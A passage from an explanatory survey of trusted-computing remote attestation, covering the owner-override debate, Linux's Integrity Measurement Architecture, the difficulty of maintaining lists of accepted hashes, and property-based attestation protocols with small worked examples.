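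Distributed computing has a similar problem. SETI@home sent parts of a large calculation to volunteers' PCs, and a dishonest volunteer could alter the program and return false results. Attestation could protect both the results and any confidential data on the volunteers' machines. In *Owner Override and Distributed Computing*, Bechtold (2003) described losing this protection as a serious drawback of owner override, since it would also affect people who don't care about copy protection.

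The main rows of Schoen's own comparison come out like this:

| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service can detect a virus on a customer's PC | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| A service can shut out rival software | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
| A game can exclude modified copies | No | Yes | No |
| A project can rely on a stranger's PC | No | Yes | No |

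Schoen defended the loss by comparing the last column with the first. A PC with an override can still do everything PCs could already do, and it can also detect viruses. Unlimited Freedom would compare the last column with the middle one, where the override prevents services that could otherwise have existed. Both comparisons are valid, and the choice between them depends on how much those services are worth. For a general-purpose PC in 2003, Schoen had the better case, because the benefits of open software were visible and most of the new services were hypothetical. His case is much weaker for a machine whose main purpose is to convince someone who distrusts its owner.

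The conflict can arise without corporate greed, as it did with the game Netrek. Its developers published the source code and wanted other people to write compatible programs. They also wanted to stop cheating, so the game's servers used a software check to admit only approved copies. Anyone who wrote a new version had to get it approved before playing with it.

### Bechtold's alternative, and a compromise

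Bechtold proposed leaving the reports truthful and regulating what services do with them. A service could refuse a customer's software for security reasons, but not to exclude a competitor. AOL, for instance, could not reject Yahoo's messaging program if it was as secure as AOL's own. He found a precedent in the settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which let the company withhold some details of its security technology, but not simply to prevent competition.

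Bechtold's rule would preserve the uses that Schoen gave up, since a game could still reject modified copies. Bechtold also doubted that an override would always be legal, given the laws against circumventing copy protection. But he saw little chance that the United States would soon adopt his rule, and he expected companies to pass off commercial motives as security. Schoen's 2004 comments suggest that this would be hard to catch, because almost any aim can count as a security goal, and video game companies had long described makers of compatible products as intruders. Bechtold was undecided between the two remedies.

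Kursawe and Stüble's design offered a compromise. Alongside the substituted values, the TPM would send the true ones, encrypted so that only its manufacturer could read them. A bank couldn't reject a customer for using another program. But if she later sued the bank over a loss, the manufacturer or the court could decrypt the true values to find out what she had been running. Bechtold (2004), in *Owner Override III*, observed that this moves the dispute from the moment of access to a later settlement or trial. That might suit a bank, which can argue about who pays, but it doesn't suit a film company, which has already handed over the film, or any other service that needs to know in advance whether a user is malicious.

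### Why the industry refused

Schoen reported in *Linux Journal* that TCG's members had so far resisted the override. By 2004 he knew one of their reasons. A company that shares trade secrets under a contract may want its partner's computers to enforce the terms, and an override would help the partner break them. Schoen considered this market mostly speculative, but he tried to accommodate it.

One of Schoen's suggestions was to make attestations slow to check. The TPM would sign the register values together with a random number and then withhold the number, so the verifier would have to search for it. Many computers could share that search, so he preferred a puzzle whose steps must be done in order. If each check took ten minutes, a company could check twenty of a partner's machines in under three and a half hours, but a website with a million visitors would need about nineteen years of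 computing time. A large firm could afford to rent that much, but few of its customers would wait ten minutes to log in.

TCG appears never to have put an override into a TPM specification, and TPM 2.0's safeguard against forged quotes hinders such an override. EFF still describes attestation as performed by hardware that the owner can't override, in an article on a newer Google system for checking Android phones. TCG does list "owner control" among its goals, but Schoen complained that it used the phrase to mean little more than the power to switch features on and off, and wrote that by this standard people control a computer if they can turn it on.

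### Checking the chip itself

Schoen's paper raises a second worry, which he credits to the cryptographer Rüdiger Weis. Owners can't easily confirm that a TPM follows its published specification. The chip holds their secret keys and regularly sends signed messages to outsiders, so a dishonest manufacturer could design it to hide information in those messages. For example, some signature schemes include a random number, and the chip could choose one that encodes part of a key. The signature would still be valid, and the owner would see nothing unusual.

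Kursawe and Stüble reported a related fear, that someone might compromise the way manufacturers create or certify endorsement keys and then produce false attestations. They proposed letting owners replace the endorsement key with their own. This would limit the damage inside a company that issues its own certificates, but outsiders would no longer have the manufacturer's certification that the chip was genuine.

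An override doesn't protect the owner from a chip that is faulty or designed to misreport, because the same chip would have to carry out the override. Refusing the owner an override doesn't protect the verifier either, since such a chip could give false reports to the verifier as easily as to the owner.

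## Linux integrity measurement and the growing list of accepted hashes

Even if a TPM reports accurately and its owner can't override it, the verifier still has to interpret the report. Microsoft tried to keep that report short by measuring only the Nexus. In 2004, Sailer and colleagues at IBM instead built the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measured an ordinary Linux PC all the way up to its applications. They claimed that it gave many of Palladium's guarantees on hardware and software that people already had. IMA added fewer than 5,000 lines of code to the Linux kernel.

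The measuring turned out to be cheap. The hard part was judging the measurements.

### What IMA hashes, and when

IMA keeps an ordered list of hashes in the kernel's memory and uses a PCR to protect the list. The first entry covers the boot process. After that, IMA adds entries as the machine loads new code:

- **Programs and shared libraries.** Before the code in a file can run, the kernel maps the file into memory and marks it as executable. IMA hashes the complete file at that moment.
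- **Kernel modules**, which are pieces of code such as drivers that extend a running kernel. IMA hashes a module when it is already in the kernel's memory but not yet active. A flaw in the program that loaded the module therefore can't falsify the measurement.
- **Scripts.** The kernel can't recognise these, because a command interpreter opens a script in the same way as any other file. The IBM team changed bash, a common Linux command interpreter, so that it asks the kernel to measure each script before running it.

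For each new hash, IMA adds an entry to the list and extends the PCR before the code runs.

A PC launches the same programs repeatedly, so IMA keeps a record of which files it has measured. If a program opens one of them for writing, IMA marks the file as possibly changed. It hashes a marked file again at the next launch, but adds an entry only if it hasn't already measured the same contents.

An administrator could try to bypass measurement, for instance by writing directly into the kernel's memory through a special interface. IMA allows the attempt but extends the PCR with a random number, which it then discards. Replaying the log no longer reproduces the PCR's value, so the machine keeps working but can't pass attestation until it restarts.

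The kernel's entry is the most important log entry for the verifier to look up, because a kernel without IMA could leave programs out of the log. The verifier should also reject an unmodified copy of bash, which would run scripts without measuring them.

### The rootkit at entry 525

To test IMA, the team attacked one of their own machines with lrk5, a popular rootkit (a set of tools that hides an intruder). Before the attack, entry 110 on the machine's list was syslogd, the program that records system events. The rootkit replaced syslogd with a malicious version of the same name. When the machine ran the replacement, IMA recorded its hash as entry 525 and left entry 110 unchanged.

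The conditions favoured the verifier because the team had a measurement list taken from the same machine before the attack and knew that nobody had updated syslogd. On a stranger's PC, a second hash for syslogd could come from a rootkit or a security update. IMA records both the same way, so the verifier needs a reference value for the new version to tell them apart.

### How little the measuring cost

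Sailer and colleagues timed IMA on a desktop PC with a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 processor. They used a tiny file, so that the times would show the overhead and not the work of hashing a large program:

| Situation when a program loads | Time IMA adds |
|---|---|
| IMA has measured the file and nobody has changed it | 0.08 microseconds |
| IMA hashes the file again and finds contents it knows | 2.56 microseconds |
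| The file is new, so IMA also extends the TPM | 5,430 microseconds |

Extending the TPM was by far the slowest step, at about 5.4 milliseconds per extension. But IMA handled more than 99.9% of calls from its cache, in the time shown in the first row. A Linux desktop accumulated 500 to 600 entries in about a week. Extending the TPM for 600 entries takes a little over three seconds in total, most of it while the machine starts. Hashing large files adds more time (about 13 milliseconds for a megabyte), but IMA rarely has to hash the same file again.

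IMA's list was also short compared with that of Terra, a 2003 system that attested virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as software on a real one. Terra hashed a virtual machine's disk block by block, producing about 20 MB of hashes for a 4 GB disk. At 20 bytes per hash, that is about a million hashes, whereas IMA's 600 would fit in 12 KB. A changed block is also hard to interpret, since it could be part of any file. IMA's entries include file names, although the 2004 version left the names out of the hash, so an attacker could edit them.

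Sailer and colleagues concluded that fingerprinting everything a machine runs was "surprisingly tractable". They were right about producing the list of fingerprints, but they didn't test whether a verifier could judge it. They assumed that the verifier could decide which fingerprints to trust, either from its own list or by relying on others who had signed the good ones.

### Counting the acceptable values

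Suppose a machine runs ten components, all recorded in one PCR, and each has five acceptable versions. If the verifier looks only at the final PCR value, it needs a reference value for every combination:

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

That assumes a fixed load order. If the ten components can load in any order, each combination has $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, and the total rises to about 35 trillion. Even with a fixed order, releasing a sixth version of one component adds $5^9$, or almost two million, new final values.

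A verifier that reads the log can look up each component separately, so it needs only $10 \times 5 = 50$ reference values, regardless of load order. A new version adds one entry. With $n$ components and $v$ versions of each, the log reduces the number of reference values from $v^n$ to $nv$.

This works only if each component's hash is independent of the others. Balfe and colleagues warned in 2008 that patches could cause a "combinatorial explosion" even within a single application, because the order in which an owner applies them may matter. If six optional patches all change the same file, that file can have $2^6 = 64$ different hashes, even if the order doesn't matter. The log records one hash for the whole file, so the patches can't be checked separately. A software maker can avoid the problem by replacing the whole file with each update, so that everyone on the same version has the same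 file.

### Who would keep the list?

A list of accepted hashes that grows by one entry per release is manageable for ten components, but a stranger's PC could be running almost anything. Sailer and colleagues noted that distrusting one program usually means distrusting the entire machine, unless something isolates that program from the rest.

The verifier's list therefore has to be almost complete. Suppose it covers 99.9% of the files that people run, and that each file on a PC has the same independent chance of being on it. A PC with 600 entries would then pass with probability

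$$0.999^{600} \approx 0.55$$

so nearly half of perfectly healthy PCs would fail. With 99% coverage, about one in 400 would pass. The real figures would be somewhat better, because unusual programs tend to cluster on the same machines. But a bank couldn't turn away even a tenth of its customers because it hadn't heard of their printer drivers.

Somebody also has to keep the list current by collecting every release from every vendor, deciding whether each one is safe, and removing it if a flaw is found. If a bank is slow to add a security patch to its list, it locks out customers who installed the patch promptly. Removing the old version quickly locks out customers who haven't updated yet, but leaving it on the list means accepting software the bank knows is vulnerable.

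*Achieving Attestation with Less Effort* (Huh, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes these difficulties for online services such as banks. A bank would have to track several operating systems and a very large number of security products, along with their old versions and perhaps important configuration files. The paper concludes that no service provider would pay for this just to improve security.

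Paul England, one of Palladium's engineers, had already reached a similar view at Microsoft in 2008, when he judged that the complexity and diversity of modern general-purpose operating systems made simple schemes based on code hashes or certificates "infeasible". His view is compatible with IBM's "surprisingly tractable" because IBM counted the hashes on one machine, while a verifier of strangers' PCs needs the hashes from all of them. England proposed giving up some detail in the attestation report to make it easier to manage and understand.

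Lee-Thorp's *Attestation in Trusted Computing* (2010) also concluded that applying attestation directly to a running system did not scale. Attestation was an active field of research by then, but Lee-Thorp found very little published work on how a verifier could check integrity information in practice.

A service could shorten its list by telling customers which software to run. Huh and colleagues describe how South Korean banks did something like this without attestation. Customers had to install the bank's choice of antivirus, firewall and keystroke-encryption software, usually as plug-ins that worked only in Internet Explorer, so they had to use Windows. This is close to the lock-in that Schoen feared. Huh and colleagues thought that most users elsewhere would refuse such a requirement, and that a bank would risk losing customers by imposing it only if the law required it to. They also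 warned that attackers would know exactly which software to search for flaws if the configuration were mandatory. They preferred a small trusted program on the customer's PC that would check the PC's software locally and report only the result, an approach related to attesting properties instead of hashes.

### Sealed data after an update

The log makes remote attestation easier, but it doesn't help with sealing, because the TPM checks only the final PCR values. Even a security update can make the sealed data inaccessible by changing those values.

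In the toy example from the first section, the genuine firmware, boot loader and kernel leave the register at 46. Suppose the owner seals a disk key to that value, and a security update then changes the kernel's measurement from 58 to 60. After the next restart the register ends at 48, so the TPM withholds the key even though the machine is healthy. Balfe and colleagues point out that the owner has to unseal the data and reseal it to the new measurements, or the data will be inaccessible after the patch.

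The safe time to reseal the key is before the restart, while the register still holds 46 and the TPM will still release the key. The update software has to work out that the new value will be 48 and seal the key to that value, which it can do only if the boot sequence is fixed. Resealing isn't practical for the register that protects IMA's list, because nobody can predict its value. An owner who wants to seal data on a general-purpose PC is therefore better off using only the registers that cover the boot process.

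Automatic updates leave little time for any of this. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) calls the lack of support for operating system updates one of the major problems in using trusted computing on production systems. Vendors may release security patches often, and machines may install them without anyone's approval. If the updater doesn't reseal the key first, the PC may require its recovery key when it restarts.

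### What a matching hash leaves out

Even with a complete and current list, the verifier would learn only which files the machine had loaded, and much of a program's behaviour depends on other things.

A correct hash for a configuration file doesn't show that a program used that file. Sailer and colleagues at IBM gave the example of an online bookshop running on Apache, a web server program. Apache reads its settings from a file called httpd.conf, and a verifier could easily recognise the hash of a good one. But a command-line option or a link in the file system can make Apache read a different file, so the genuine httpd.conf could be measured correctly and never used. Only Apache can determine which file it is reading and why, so someone has to modify Apache to measure its settings. Each program that runs scripts needs a similar change. The change to bash took two lines of code, but the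 team expected to need more help from application programmers for others, such as Perl and Java.

Data is harder to verify, because no fixed hash of the bookshop's order database would stay correct. The verifier needs to know whether only trustworthy programs have changed it. PRIMA, a later design, was meant to establish this from the access rules of SELinux, a Linux security system that controls which programs may read or write which files. It used the rules to find a minimal set of programs that the machine's integrity depends on, so that only the code and unchanging files in that set needed measuring.

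Sassu (2018), in *Simple RA Protocol*, thought PRIMA was unlikely to find a small set of relevant programs in practice, because a general-purpose policy has to allow for every way people might use the system. The policy in Fedora, a Linux distribution, contained about 100,000 rules granting access, but a running system used only about 2.5% of them. He proposed finding the relevant programs by observing how programs interact on the particular machine. This gives a smaller set, but each kind of machine needs its own analysis.

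A hash also can't reveal flaws that nobody has found yet. IBM's 4758 secure coprocessor is a good test of how far measurement can go, because it ran only one application at a time, in isolation, and checked the code before loading it. Researchers still compromised applications on it by sending inputs that the applications handled badly. The applications were genuine, so their hashes would have matched. A verifier that can't rely on a hash to predict how one isolated program will behave can rely on it even less for 600 programs that share a PC.

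IMA is therefore better at finding some problems than at proving that there are none. Sailer and colleagues made the same point, comparing it to tools that find bugs in a program without proving it correct. A verifier can use IMA to find a rootkit or an outdated library, which is useful to anyone who manages many machines.

### The easier case of dedicated servers

A server that does one job avoids many of these difficulties. The IBM team's typical web server accumulated about 250 entries, half as many as a desktop, and had much less reason to load anything new. If the people who maintain the list also install the updates, they can try each update on a test machine and add the new hashes to the list before installing it everywhere else. The list then only has to cover the software they install. An unfamiliar hash on such a server is also a strong warning, whereas on a stranger's PC it probably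 means very little.

Sailer and colleagues limited their conclusion to machines that people don't use for software development. A developer's PC constantly compiles new programs, with hashes that no vendor has published. Frequent changes can also make the measurement log impractically long. IMA can cap the log's length, but once the log reaches the cap, IMA records new measurements only in the PCR, and the log no longer matches it.

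In *On the Feasibility of Remote Attestation for Web Services*, Lyle and Martin (2009) examined the common criticism that lists of acceptable software take too much effort to maintain. They quantified the problem and argued that attestation "may not be too fragile" for web services. The claim is cautious and concerns the servers that provide a service, not its users' PCs. Lyle and Martin also co-wrote the 2011 paper with Huh and Kim, so they considered attestation plausible for servers but too expensive for customers' PCs.

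The advantage shrinks when servers belong to several organisations. In a computational grid, where institutions share their machines for large calculations, each institution may keep its own list of approved software. *Managing application whitelists in trusted distributed systems* warns that conflicts between these lists will make many useful services appear untrustworthy. A stable server can still fail verification because the verifier's institution approved a different version of the same library.

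A server that only runs AI models also has a fixed job, though its list of accepted hashes would have to include those of its AI chips' firmware.

### IMA and reference values in 2026

IMA is now a standard part of the Linux kernel. One verifier for it is Keylime, an open-source attestation system that can check a machine's boot log, IMA log and PCR values. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, an operator can use the result to decide whether to release the key to an encrypted data store. The operator still has to supply a policy on what to accept, and the documentation warns that security depends heavily on the deployment.

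Most attestation in use is narrower than IBM's 2004 attempt. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) observe that it mainly covers a few components of a system. They argue that a clever attacker could exploit this to mislead the verifier, and they propose attestations built in layers. Their criticism is reasonable, but covering few components also keeps the verifier's list short, and each added layer needs its own reference values.

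An IETF working group is developing a common format for distributing those values, called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), in which a vendor can publish its products' measurements for any verifier to read. *Scaling Remote Attestation*, a workshop account from the industry group GlobalPlatform, describes CoRIM and Veraison, an open-source project for building verifiers, as informing future commercial deployments. This suggests that many vendors and verifiers don't yet rely on them.

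Fedora has taken a simpler approach that needs no list of hashes for its own files. *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI* describes an optional add-on to the distribution's software installer that attaches Fedora's signature to every file it installs. Each entry in the IMA log can then contain the file's hash and a signature on that hash. The verifier needs only Fedora's public certificate to confirm that a file is authentic, and updates arrive with new signatures. In the earlier example, the verifier could tell a Fedora update to syslogd from a rootkit's replacement without having seen either hash before. Sailer and colleagues suggested in 2004 that trusted parties could sign good measurements. An advantage of Fedora's version is that the signer already makes or packages the software.

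With signatures, the verifier doesn't have to collect hashes of Fedora's files, but it still needs a list of the versions it no longer accepts. If someone finds a serious flaw in syslogd, Fedora can issue a corrected version, but its signature on the old file remains valid. An attacker could reinstall the old version, and every entry in the log would still have a genuine signature. Programs from other vendors, or ones the owner compiled herself, have no Fedora signature, so the verifier has to judge them some other way.

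## Attesting properties instead of exact software

Fedora's signatures let a verifier accept files it has never seen, but only if they come from Fedora. In 2004 two research groups independently proposed a more general solution, in which a computer proves that it has the property the verifier requires without revealing its hashes. A bank, for example, needs to know whether other software on a customer's PC could read her password, but not which printer driver she has installed. The idea became known as property-based attestation, and researchers began calling the older method binary attestation because it identifies exact binary files.

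Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* informally defines a property as an aspect of how a platform behaves with respect to some requirement. Its examples include keeping processes strictly separate and having built-in measures that comply with privacy law. *Property Attestation* (2004), by Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory, adds the absence of certain vulnerabilities and a high probability that a server farm will be available around the clock. Some of these properties would be much easier to check than others.

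### The complaints against binary attestation

Sadeghi and Stüble worried most about discrimination. Like Schoen, they expected verifiers to approve a few popular systems and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Stüble's earlier remedy, proposed with Kursawe, let owners substitute values in their reports. Attesting properties offered a way to prevent discrimination while keeping the reports truthful. A Linux PC and a Windows PC could both prove that they isolate programs without revealing which operating system they run.

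Binary attestation also reveals a PC's complete configuration, which shows an attacker which flaws to try. Poritz and colleagues added that this disclosure weakens anonymous attestation, since an unusual set of programs can identify a PC even if the TPM's signature doesn't.

Updating a PC can lock its owner out of sealed data, and so can restoring a backup on a different PC, even one that is just as secure. Sealing the data to a property would avoid both problems if the new configuration had the same property as the old one.

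The IBM group also objected that binary attestation scales poorly, but thought it could work well on a company network where the devices have only a few stable configurations. They were trying to fix it for other settings.

### What an ideal scheme would do

Sadeghi and Stüble listed eight requirements. An ideal scheme would:

1. attest only configurations that someone has certified;
2. let the participants detect misbehaviour by the certifier;
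3. allow the certifier to withdraw its approval, for example after someone breaks a type of TPM;
4. prevent verifiers from favouring particular configurations or learning which one a PC has;
5. prevent verifiers from linking two attestations to the same PC;
6. keep sealed data available after any change that preserves the property;
7. let users choose which properties to attest;
8. add little complexity to the TPM.

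Ideally, a component would examine a configuration and work out its properties automatically. Sadeghi and Stüble thought this was difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They hoped that proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof about its behaviour, might eventually allow it for some properties. Until then, a person or organisation would have to judge each configuration.

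### A third party that certifies configurations

The judge is a trusted third party that examines configuration $C$ and signs a property certificate stating that $C$ has property $P$. The judge can then go offline, because the PC can store the certificate and reuse it.

In the simplest version, the TPM does the checking. It receives the requested property, a nonce, the certificate and the certifier's public key. If the signature is valid and the configuration in the certificate matches the PCRs, the TPM signs the property together with the nonce. The bank sees this signature but no hashes. But the TPM needs new functions, which would make it more expensive.

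The PC could run the same check in software, but then both the bank and the owner would have to trust that software. Sadeghi and Stüble considered ordinary operating systems unsuitable because an administrator can bypass their protections and attackers can exploit their bugs. They proposed running the check on a small security kernel, such as Palladium's Nexus, though the verifier would still need the kernel's hash.

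Poritz and colleagues instead put a verification proxy between the PC and the bank:

1. The bank sends the proxy a nonce, the identity of the PC's attestation key and a list of the certifiers it trusts.
2. The proxy requests an ordinary quote from the PC and receives it, with the log, over a confidential channel.
3. The proxy reconstructs the configuration and looks up property certificates for its components.
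4. The proxy sends the bank a signed list of the properties it could establish.

The proxy might be a dedicated server, a company's firewall or an isolated compartment on the PC itself. The proxy can prove its own integrity by binary attestation, which is manageable because only a few proxy configurations need approval. The bank can still learn something about the PC's software from its choice of certifiers. If the bank trusts only one software vendor and the PC passes, the PC must be running only that vendor's software.

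### Proving that a certificate exists without showing it

A proxy sees everything on the PC, so the owner has to trust it. Cryptography can remove the need for the proxy. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) describes how a PC can prove that it holds a certificate for its current configuration without revealing either one. The protocol uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

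The TPM begins by making a commitment, a number that fixes the configuration but hides it:

$$K = g^{c} h^{r} \bmod q$$

Here $c$ is the configuration encoded as a number, $r$ is a fresh random number, and $g$, $h$ and the large prime $q$ are public. The TPM signs $K$ together with the verifier's nonce and gives $r$ to the PC's software. Because the TPM reads $c$ from its own registers, the software can't commit to a configuration the PC doesn't have.

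The certificate consists of three numbers, $A$, $e$ and $v$, that satisfy

$$Z = A^{e} R_0^{c} R_1^{p} S^{v} \bmod n$$

where $p$ is the property and the remaining letters are the certifier's public key. Only the certifier can construct such numbers for a new configuration. Before each attestation, the PC disguises $A$ by multiplying it by $S^w$ for a random $w$, and subtracts $we$ from $v$ to compensate. The equation still holds, but the verifier can't recognise the certificate from last time.

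The PC then proves that it knows secret numbers satisfying both equations. It multiplies each secret by a challenge number, adds a separate random number to each product and sends the sums. The challenge is a hash of the other values and the nonce, so the PC can't pick one that would make a false proof pass. The random numbers hide the secrets, but the sums pass the verifier's checks only if the PC knows the secrets. The verifier uses the same sum for the configuration in both checks, so the configuration in the certificate must be the one the TPM committed to.

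### Three configurations and a withdrawn certificate

For an example with small numbers, let $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and keep only remainders after division by 23. A certifier has certified that three configurations isolate programs from one another: a Linux system (numbered 3), a current Windows system (numbered 5), and an older Windows system (numbered 7). Someone then finds a flaw in the older Windows system, so the certifier withdraws that system's certificate.

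Withdrawing the certificate doesn't erase it from anyone's PC. Its numbers still satisfy the equation, so a PC running configuration 7 can still complete the proof. The verifier needs a second check, which compares the commitment with the withdrawn configuration $x$. The PC chooses another random number, $b$, and calculates

$$D = h^{rb} \left(\frac{K}{g^{x}}\right)^{-b} = g^{b(x-c)} \bmod q$$

If the PC has the withdrawn configuration, $x - c$ is zero and $D$ is 1. Otherwise $D$ is some other number. The PC also has to prove that it calculated $D$ from the same commitment, so it can't hide a withdrawn configuration by sending a made-up number.

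With $b = 3$ and suitable choices of $r$, the three PCs produce these results:

| Configuration | $r$ | Commitment $K$ | Proof of a certificate | $D$ for withdrawn configuration 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Linux | 7 | 16 | Valid | 2 | Accept |
| 5, current Windows | 4 | 16 | Valid | 18 | Accept |
| 7, older Windows | 1 | 16 | Valid | 1 | Reject |

All three commitments are 16, so the verifier cannot learn anything about the configuration from the commitment alone. The bank accepts the Linux PC and the current Windows PC without learning which is which.

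Chen and colleagues let the PC and the verifier negotiate the list of withdrawn configurations. If the certifier is slow to react to a flaw, the bank can add the flawed configuration itself. But the bank could also add every Linux configuration and turn away anyone who couldn't prove they were running something else. An owner could refuse to take part, but she would then lose the service, which is the problem Schoen described.

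### Agreeing on a list instead

Two people who want to communicate privately may not want an outside certifier. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a version for this situation. The PC and the verifier first agree on a list of trustworthy configurations. The PC then proves that its configuration is on the list, without revealing which one it is.

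The proof uses a ring signature, which shows that the signer holds one of several private keys without revealing which one. The TPM makes and signs a commitment as before. Both sides then divide the commitment by $g^{c}$ for each configuration on the list and treat the results as public keys. For the PC's true configuration, the division cancels $g^{c}$ and leaves $h^r$. The PC knows $r$, which is the private key for that entry, so it can sign.

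In the example, the two sides would leave the flawed configuration 7 off the list. Dividing 16 by $2^3$ and by $2^5$ gives the public keys 2 and 12. The current Windows PC can sign because its $r$ is 4 and $3^4$ leaves a remainder of 12. The older Windows PC has an $r$ of 1, which gives 3, and that isn't one of the public keys. With numbers this small, it could find another private key by trial and error, but not with the 1,024-bit numbers the paper suggests.

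A longer list protects the owner's privacy better, because the configuration is harder to guess, and it adds no work for the TPM. A verifier can also narrow down the configuration by asking twice with different lists. If a PC passes with configurations 3 and 5, and then with 5 and 9, it must have configuration 5. Chen and colleagues recommend that PCs refuse short lists and follow a policy that prevents such repeated questions. Lee-Thorp describes another trick, in which the verifier proposes a long list with one real configuration and fills the rest with random values, so only one entry could match a working PC.

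### Letting a virtual machine check the behaviour

All of these protocols depend on someone having judged the software beforehand. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed checking the program on the PC instead. It uses a language virtual machine, a program such as Java's that runs portable code and controls everything the code does. The operating system attests to the hashes of the virtual machine and its standard libraries. The virtual machine then attests to the properties it has checked in the programs it runs.

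Their first prototype checked a file-sharing program similar to Gnutella, whose users send one another messages about who is connected and who has which files. Nobody verifies these messages, so an attacker can flood a victim with traffic by falsely announcing that the victim's PC has a popular file. A server sent the virtual machine a small program that checked outgoing messages to confirm that any address they announced was the sender's real address and that any file they listed existed.

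The checks added no measurable delay. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without them. Any file-sharing program could pass, including one new to the server, if its messages were truthful. Binary attestation couldn't offer this to developers of compatible software.

The second prototype was for a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' PCs. The virtual machine timed a typical calculation and tested the accuracy of the PC's arithmetic, so that the project could give each volunteer suitable work. These tests measured what the PC could do but didn't show that a volunteer would return honest results.

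Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates started with the operating system rather than a chip. Even with a TPM, a verifier would still need reference values for the virtual machine and everything loaded before it, including the operating system. The approach shortens the list of reference values only for applications.

The properties in the prototypes were also unusually easy to check. A false address is visible in a single message, but a program that leaks a password may look normal until it does so. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that few existing analyses could establish the properties a remote server would want. Most were designed to protect a PC from the programs it runs. Lee-Thorp noted that Java's checker proves only that a program follows the language's rules.

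### Why the schemes stayed in research papers

In a 2005 blog post, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, Bechtold expected the property-based schemes to be easier to implement than the semantic one and to suit more applications. He wondered whether any of them would get beyond research papers. In 2008 Balfe and colleagues still listed verifying attestation evidence in practice among the main challenges for trusted computing. Two years later Lee-Thorp wrote that attempts to fix attestation had "promised much and delivered little".

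Chen and colleagues proved their protocols secure under standard assumptions. The protocols required a change to the TPM, because the chip had no command for committing to its configuration and signing the result. Chen and colleagues thought new firmware would be enough. The need for this change was an obstacle, but manufacturers had already added a complicated anonymous signature scheme to the TPM for privacy, so they might have added this command too if there had been a working supply of certificates.

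There was no such certifier, because it would have had to take over the bank's long list. Sadeghi and Stüble's certificates cover whole configurations, so any change to a component requires a new certificate. The previous section's example of ten components with five versions each would need almost ten million certificates. The certifier also couldn't know in advance which combinations people would install.

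IBM's scheme avoids those numbers by certifying components separately, but components that are each certified may not be safe together. Lee-Thorp pointed out that attackers often combine several weaknesses, none of which has to be serious alone. Examining each component separately takes little work but can miss how they interact, and there are too many whole configurations to examine them all. A small, isolated system like the Nexus would make either task easier, but it would also make binary attestation easier.

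It was also unclear what the certificates should certify. Sadeghi and Stüble admitted that not even content providers could formally specify the properties they wanted. They suggested that groups of users and companies agree on standard profiles, similar to those used in the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating product security. Poritz and colleagues gave the example of a SuSE Linux system that had passed such an evaluation. But these evaluations are expensive, and Lee-Thorp reported that only a handful of commodity software products had been evaluated to any degree of assurance.

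The property "free of known vulnerabilities" is easier to understand than a formal profile, but it can stop being true overnight. For the scheme in which the TPM checks certificates, Sadeghi and Stüble considered short-lived certificates but called this solution "unsatisfying". If certificates lasted 30 days, a PC with a known flaw could keep passing attestation for up to a month, and the certifier would have to renew every good certificate about twelve times a year. A list of withdrawn configurations takes effect faster, but somebody has to identify every configuration that contains the flaw. The list also locks out customers who haven't updated, as removing an old hash would.

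Nobody had a good reason to act as the certifier. Chen and colleagues expected certifiers to follow the usual practice of accepting liability for intentional misbehaviour but not for weaknesses they failed to notice. A bank that lost money because of a certifier's honest mistake would bear the loss itself. Making the certifier liable would protect the bank, but Lee-Thorp thought certifiers would already face significant cost and liability for no apparent business benefit. The 2008 protocol removes the certifier, but then the bank has to decide which configurations to accept and must again keep a list of hashes.

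It was also uncertain whether the owner would gain privacy. Lee-Thorp argued that an unusual set of properties can identify a PC much as an unusual set of programs can, and may do so for longer because properties are meant to survive updates. Sadeghi and Stüble noted that a verifier might also recognise an operating system from the way it communicates over a network. A bank that wanted to exclude Linux could therefore perhaps do so without looking at the attestation.

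### Signers and verdicts

In a weaker version of the idea that has survived, the PC reports who signed its software. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 design by Kühn and others that was a step toward this. Instead of storing file hashes in the TPM, its modified boot process stores values that represent properties. One such value could be the public key that goes with a property certificate. The verifier still needs the boot loader's hash, because the boot loader decides what to record.

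PCR 7 works similarly on ordinary PCs, since it records the keys that secure boot used to check the startup software. If a vendor signs an update with the same key, PCR 7 keeps its value, and data sealed to that value stays available. Fedora's file signatures apply the same principle to programs that run after startup.

A signature is much easier to get than a property certificate because the vendor has its own reasons to sign. But it identifies only who approved the software, so the verifier has to infer how the software behaves from the vendor's reputation. It also doesn't prevent discrimination, since a bank can accept Microsoft's key and reject Fedora's. Withdrawing approval is still awkward because, as with Fedora's files, a flawed old boot loader keeps passing until someone adds it to secure boot's list of forbidden software. PCR 7 covers that list too, so adding an entry changes the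 register and can make sealed data inaccessible.

The idea of reporting a verdict on a device also survived. In the IETF's RATS architecture, published in 2023, a verifier examines the device's measurements and produces an attestation result, which a relying party uses to decide how to treat the device. The result can be a yes or no, or a more detailed set of claims. A bank, as the relying party, could hire a security company as its verifier, much as Poritz and colleagues had imagined with their proxy.

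The architecture describes two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the device sends its measurements to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the device sends its measurements to the relying party, which passes them to the verifier. The passport model is better for the owner's privacy because the relying party never receives the measurements, although the verifier still does.

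An attestation result may mean only that every measurement was on the verifier's list, without establishing a property in the sense proposed in 2004. That makes the result practical to produce and lets many relying parties share one verifier. In RATS, a separate role supplies the reference values. A router's manufacturer can fill that role, but no single company can supply the values for everything on a stranger's PC.

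## Proving a chip is genuine without naming it

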